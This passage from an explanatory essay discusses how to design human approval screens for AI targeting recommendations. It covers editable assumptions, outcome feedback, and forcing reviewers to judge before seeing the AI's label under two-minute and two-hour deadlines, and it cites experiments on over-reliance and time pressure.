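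Steering means changing what an automated process does before it finishes. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to do this, but a modern planning tool could offer many. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which software split data-analysis tasks into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit. This made users better at checking and steering the results.

In the bridge example, the screen might list the assumptions behind each plan: fuel arrives on Tuesday, the road can carry tanks, the enemy comes from the east. A planner who distrusts the depot can change Tuesday to Thursday, predict which plans will fail, and immediately see which do, though the result shows only what the software calculates. This exercise also takes time, and planners can't edit an assumption that the software has left off the list.

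### Showing what happened later

Many systems already record who approved what. Adding the outcome to that record would give reviewers some of the feedback they usually lack, but showing only whether a decision was right may teach them little. Gajos and Mamykina cite earlier work in which people told only "right" or "wrong" learned no more than people given no feedback. In their first experiment, people who also got a short reason improved by 0.33 on the later test, compared with 0.19 for those who got only the verdict.

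A useful record of a past decision would show the original image, the reviewer's first judgement, the software's label, the later evidence and the feature that should have identified the vehicle. Reviewers should also see any rejected vehicles that a drone followed. When nobody knows what a vehicle was, the record should be marked "unknown", so that reviewers don't treat a lack of evidence as proof that the decision was right.

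If the outcome arrives weeks later, a one-line reason saved with the decision would remind the reviewer why they made it. Finding out what each truck was may take far more work than changing the screen.

### One approval screen, two time limits

Time pressure changes which design is best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 members of the public choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. Half the experimental groups saw timers that hurried them.

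| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not hurried, advice first** | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| **Not hurried, own answer first** | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **Hurried, advice first** | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| **Hurried, own answer first** | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| **Hurried, no AI** | 51% | 44 | – |

Without time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation took almost no extra time. Under time pressure, it took 14 seconds longer and made people much less likely to follow poor advice, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. People under time pressure did far worse without AI, so an interface for urgent decisions shouldn't withhold the recommendation altogether.

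Now take an invented approval screen. It shows a close-up of the truck under the trees, the words "LAUNCHER 93%" in red, a paragraph of reasons, and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". In one version of the story, the truck is raising its tube and the reviewer has two minutes. In the other, it is parked and the reviewer has two hours. (The times below are guesses about a sensible division of work, except where a study supports them.)

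For the two-minute decision, the reviewer first sees the image without a label and taps "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell". Ten seconds should be enough, since Kahn and colleagues allowed no more than that for each aircraft. The label then appears for another 15 seconds of review, with one contrast drawn on the image, such as the feature that separates a launcher from a crane. A line at the top, which takes five seconds to read, shows whether the sensors are working and what the "Approve" button will do. The reviewer has the remaining 90 seconds to consider the houses nearby and the rules of engagement, and to talk to a colleague. A third button, "Hold", requests another image.

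The two-hour screen starts with 20 minutes of evidence, without the label. The reviewer writes down a judgement, a reason and what would change their mind. The screen then shows the label and the contrasting explanation, with links to the original reports. Over the next 40 minutes, the reviewer can ask for another drone pass, remove a doubtful source to see whether the label changes, or try a different time for the strike. A second analyst spends 20 minutes on the evidence without seeing the label or the first analyst's answer. That leaves 40 minutes for legal advice and a discussion of the expected harm.

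| Feature | In two minutes | In two hours | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own judgement first** | One tap | A written judgement and reason | Time, and some reviewers will cling to a wrong first answer |
| **Evidence without a verdict** | Only until the tap | For the first 20 minutes | Slower decisions, and errors if the reviewer lacks skill |
| **Explanation** | One contrast, marked on the image | Contrast, sources and original reports | Long text may persuade without informing |
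| **Uncertainty** | The likeliest alternative and the state of the sensors | Also the software's past record in similar places | Reviewers may reject more right labels |
| **Steering** | "Hold" | Editable sources, timing and assumptions | The launcher may leave, and a drone is busy |
| **Second opinion** | Only if the reviewer and the software disagree | Always, and independent | Another analyst's time |
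| **Past outcomes** | After the shift | Similar cases, after the first judgement | Someone has to find out what each truck was |

Showing evidence without a verdict and showing past outcomes with reasons probably teach operators the most, but both are hard to fit into two minutes. A unit that makes only fast decisions would need to provide that learning at another time. A 30-second wait, one of the designs tested on the meals, would use a quarter of the two minutes and give the reviewer nothing specific to do.

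People who get used to deciding quickly may also keep doing so when they have more time. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, participants who had worked under a timer kept answering quickly after the researchers removed it. A reviewer who has spent the morning on two-minute decisions may need a break, or a different screen, before starting a two-hour one.

### Does friction lose battles?

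Anything that slows an approval gives a launcher longer to fire. The cost depends on how many mistakes the delay prevents:

reviewer time per mistake prevented = extra time / (share of advice that is wrong × fall in the share of wrong advice followed)

In the hurried puzzles, answering first took 14 extra seconds and lowered the share of poor advice that people followed by 15 percentage points. If targeting software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers respond as the puzzle-solvers did, answering first would take about 78 minutes of extra reviewer time for each wrong label it stops someone from following (14 / (0.02 × 0.15), or about 4,700 seconds). If enemy decoys raise the error rate to 10%, the time drops to about 16 minutes.

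Most commanders would use 78 minutes of staff time to avoid bombing a family's lorry. But a 14-second delay matters more for some decisions than others. It makes no difference when the target is a parked truck, but a crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have 14 seconds. For the fastest decisions, people have to think beforehand, when they choose what the system may fire at and under what conditions.

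A headquarters could also slow down only some decisions. Exploratory results from the alien puzzles suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice improved accuracy on hard questions for people who tended to rely too much on the AI. Others were usually faster and about as accurate when they saw the advice first. How much people relied on the AI in the first half of the session predicted how much they relied on it in the second, so software could in principle adjust the screen to each reviewer.

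Switching between screens has its own risks. When participants weren't hurried, those whose AI help varied from puzzle to puzzle relied more on advice shown before they answered than those who always saw the advice first. Software also can't reliably identify the hard cases, because it may assign its highest confidence to a good decoy. A unit could reduce that risk by also requiring operators to judge a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's advice.

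### When people dislike what helps them

People generally prefer to avoid mental effort, which puts designs that work by making them think at a disadvantage. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Radboud University researchers found this preference across many kinds of task in an analysis of more than 100 studies.

The best-known evidence that users dislike forcing designs is weaker than it sounds. Buçinca and colleagues asked workers to rate on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently. The average was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers did find the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also did worse when its AI was wrong, but this is a correlation. People who rely heavily on an AI may like it because it saves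 them work, regardless of the interface.

Ratings are still a poor guide to learning. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people rated some language-model explanations highly but learned no more from them than from working alone, although this finding came from exploratory comparisons of small groups. In the admission-test study, by contrast, the language model's explanations helped people most, and people also rated them clearer than the expert's. An army choosing between two screens should therefore test how well reviewers do when the advice is wrong and when they have no advice, and assess their opinions of the screens separately.

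Their opinions still matter, because people find ways around a screen they resent. A reviewer who finds the first judgement pointless can tap "launcher" every time without looking, and the record will still contain a first judgement for every case. Planting a few cranes among the cases would reveal the habit, and asking the reviewer what is wrong with the screen might too.
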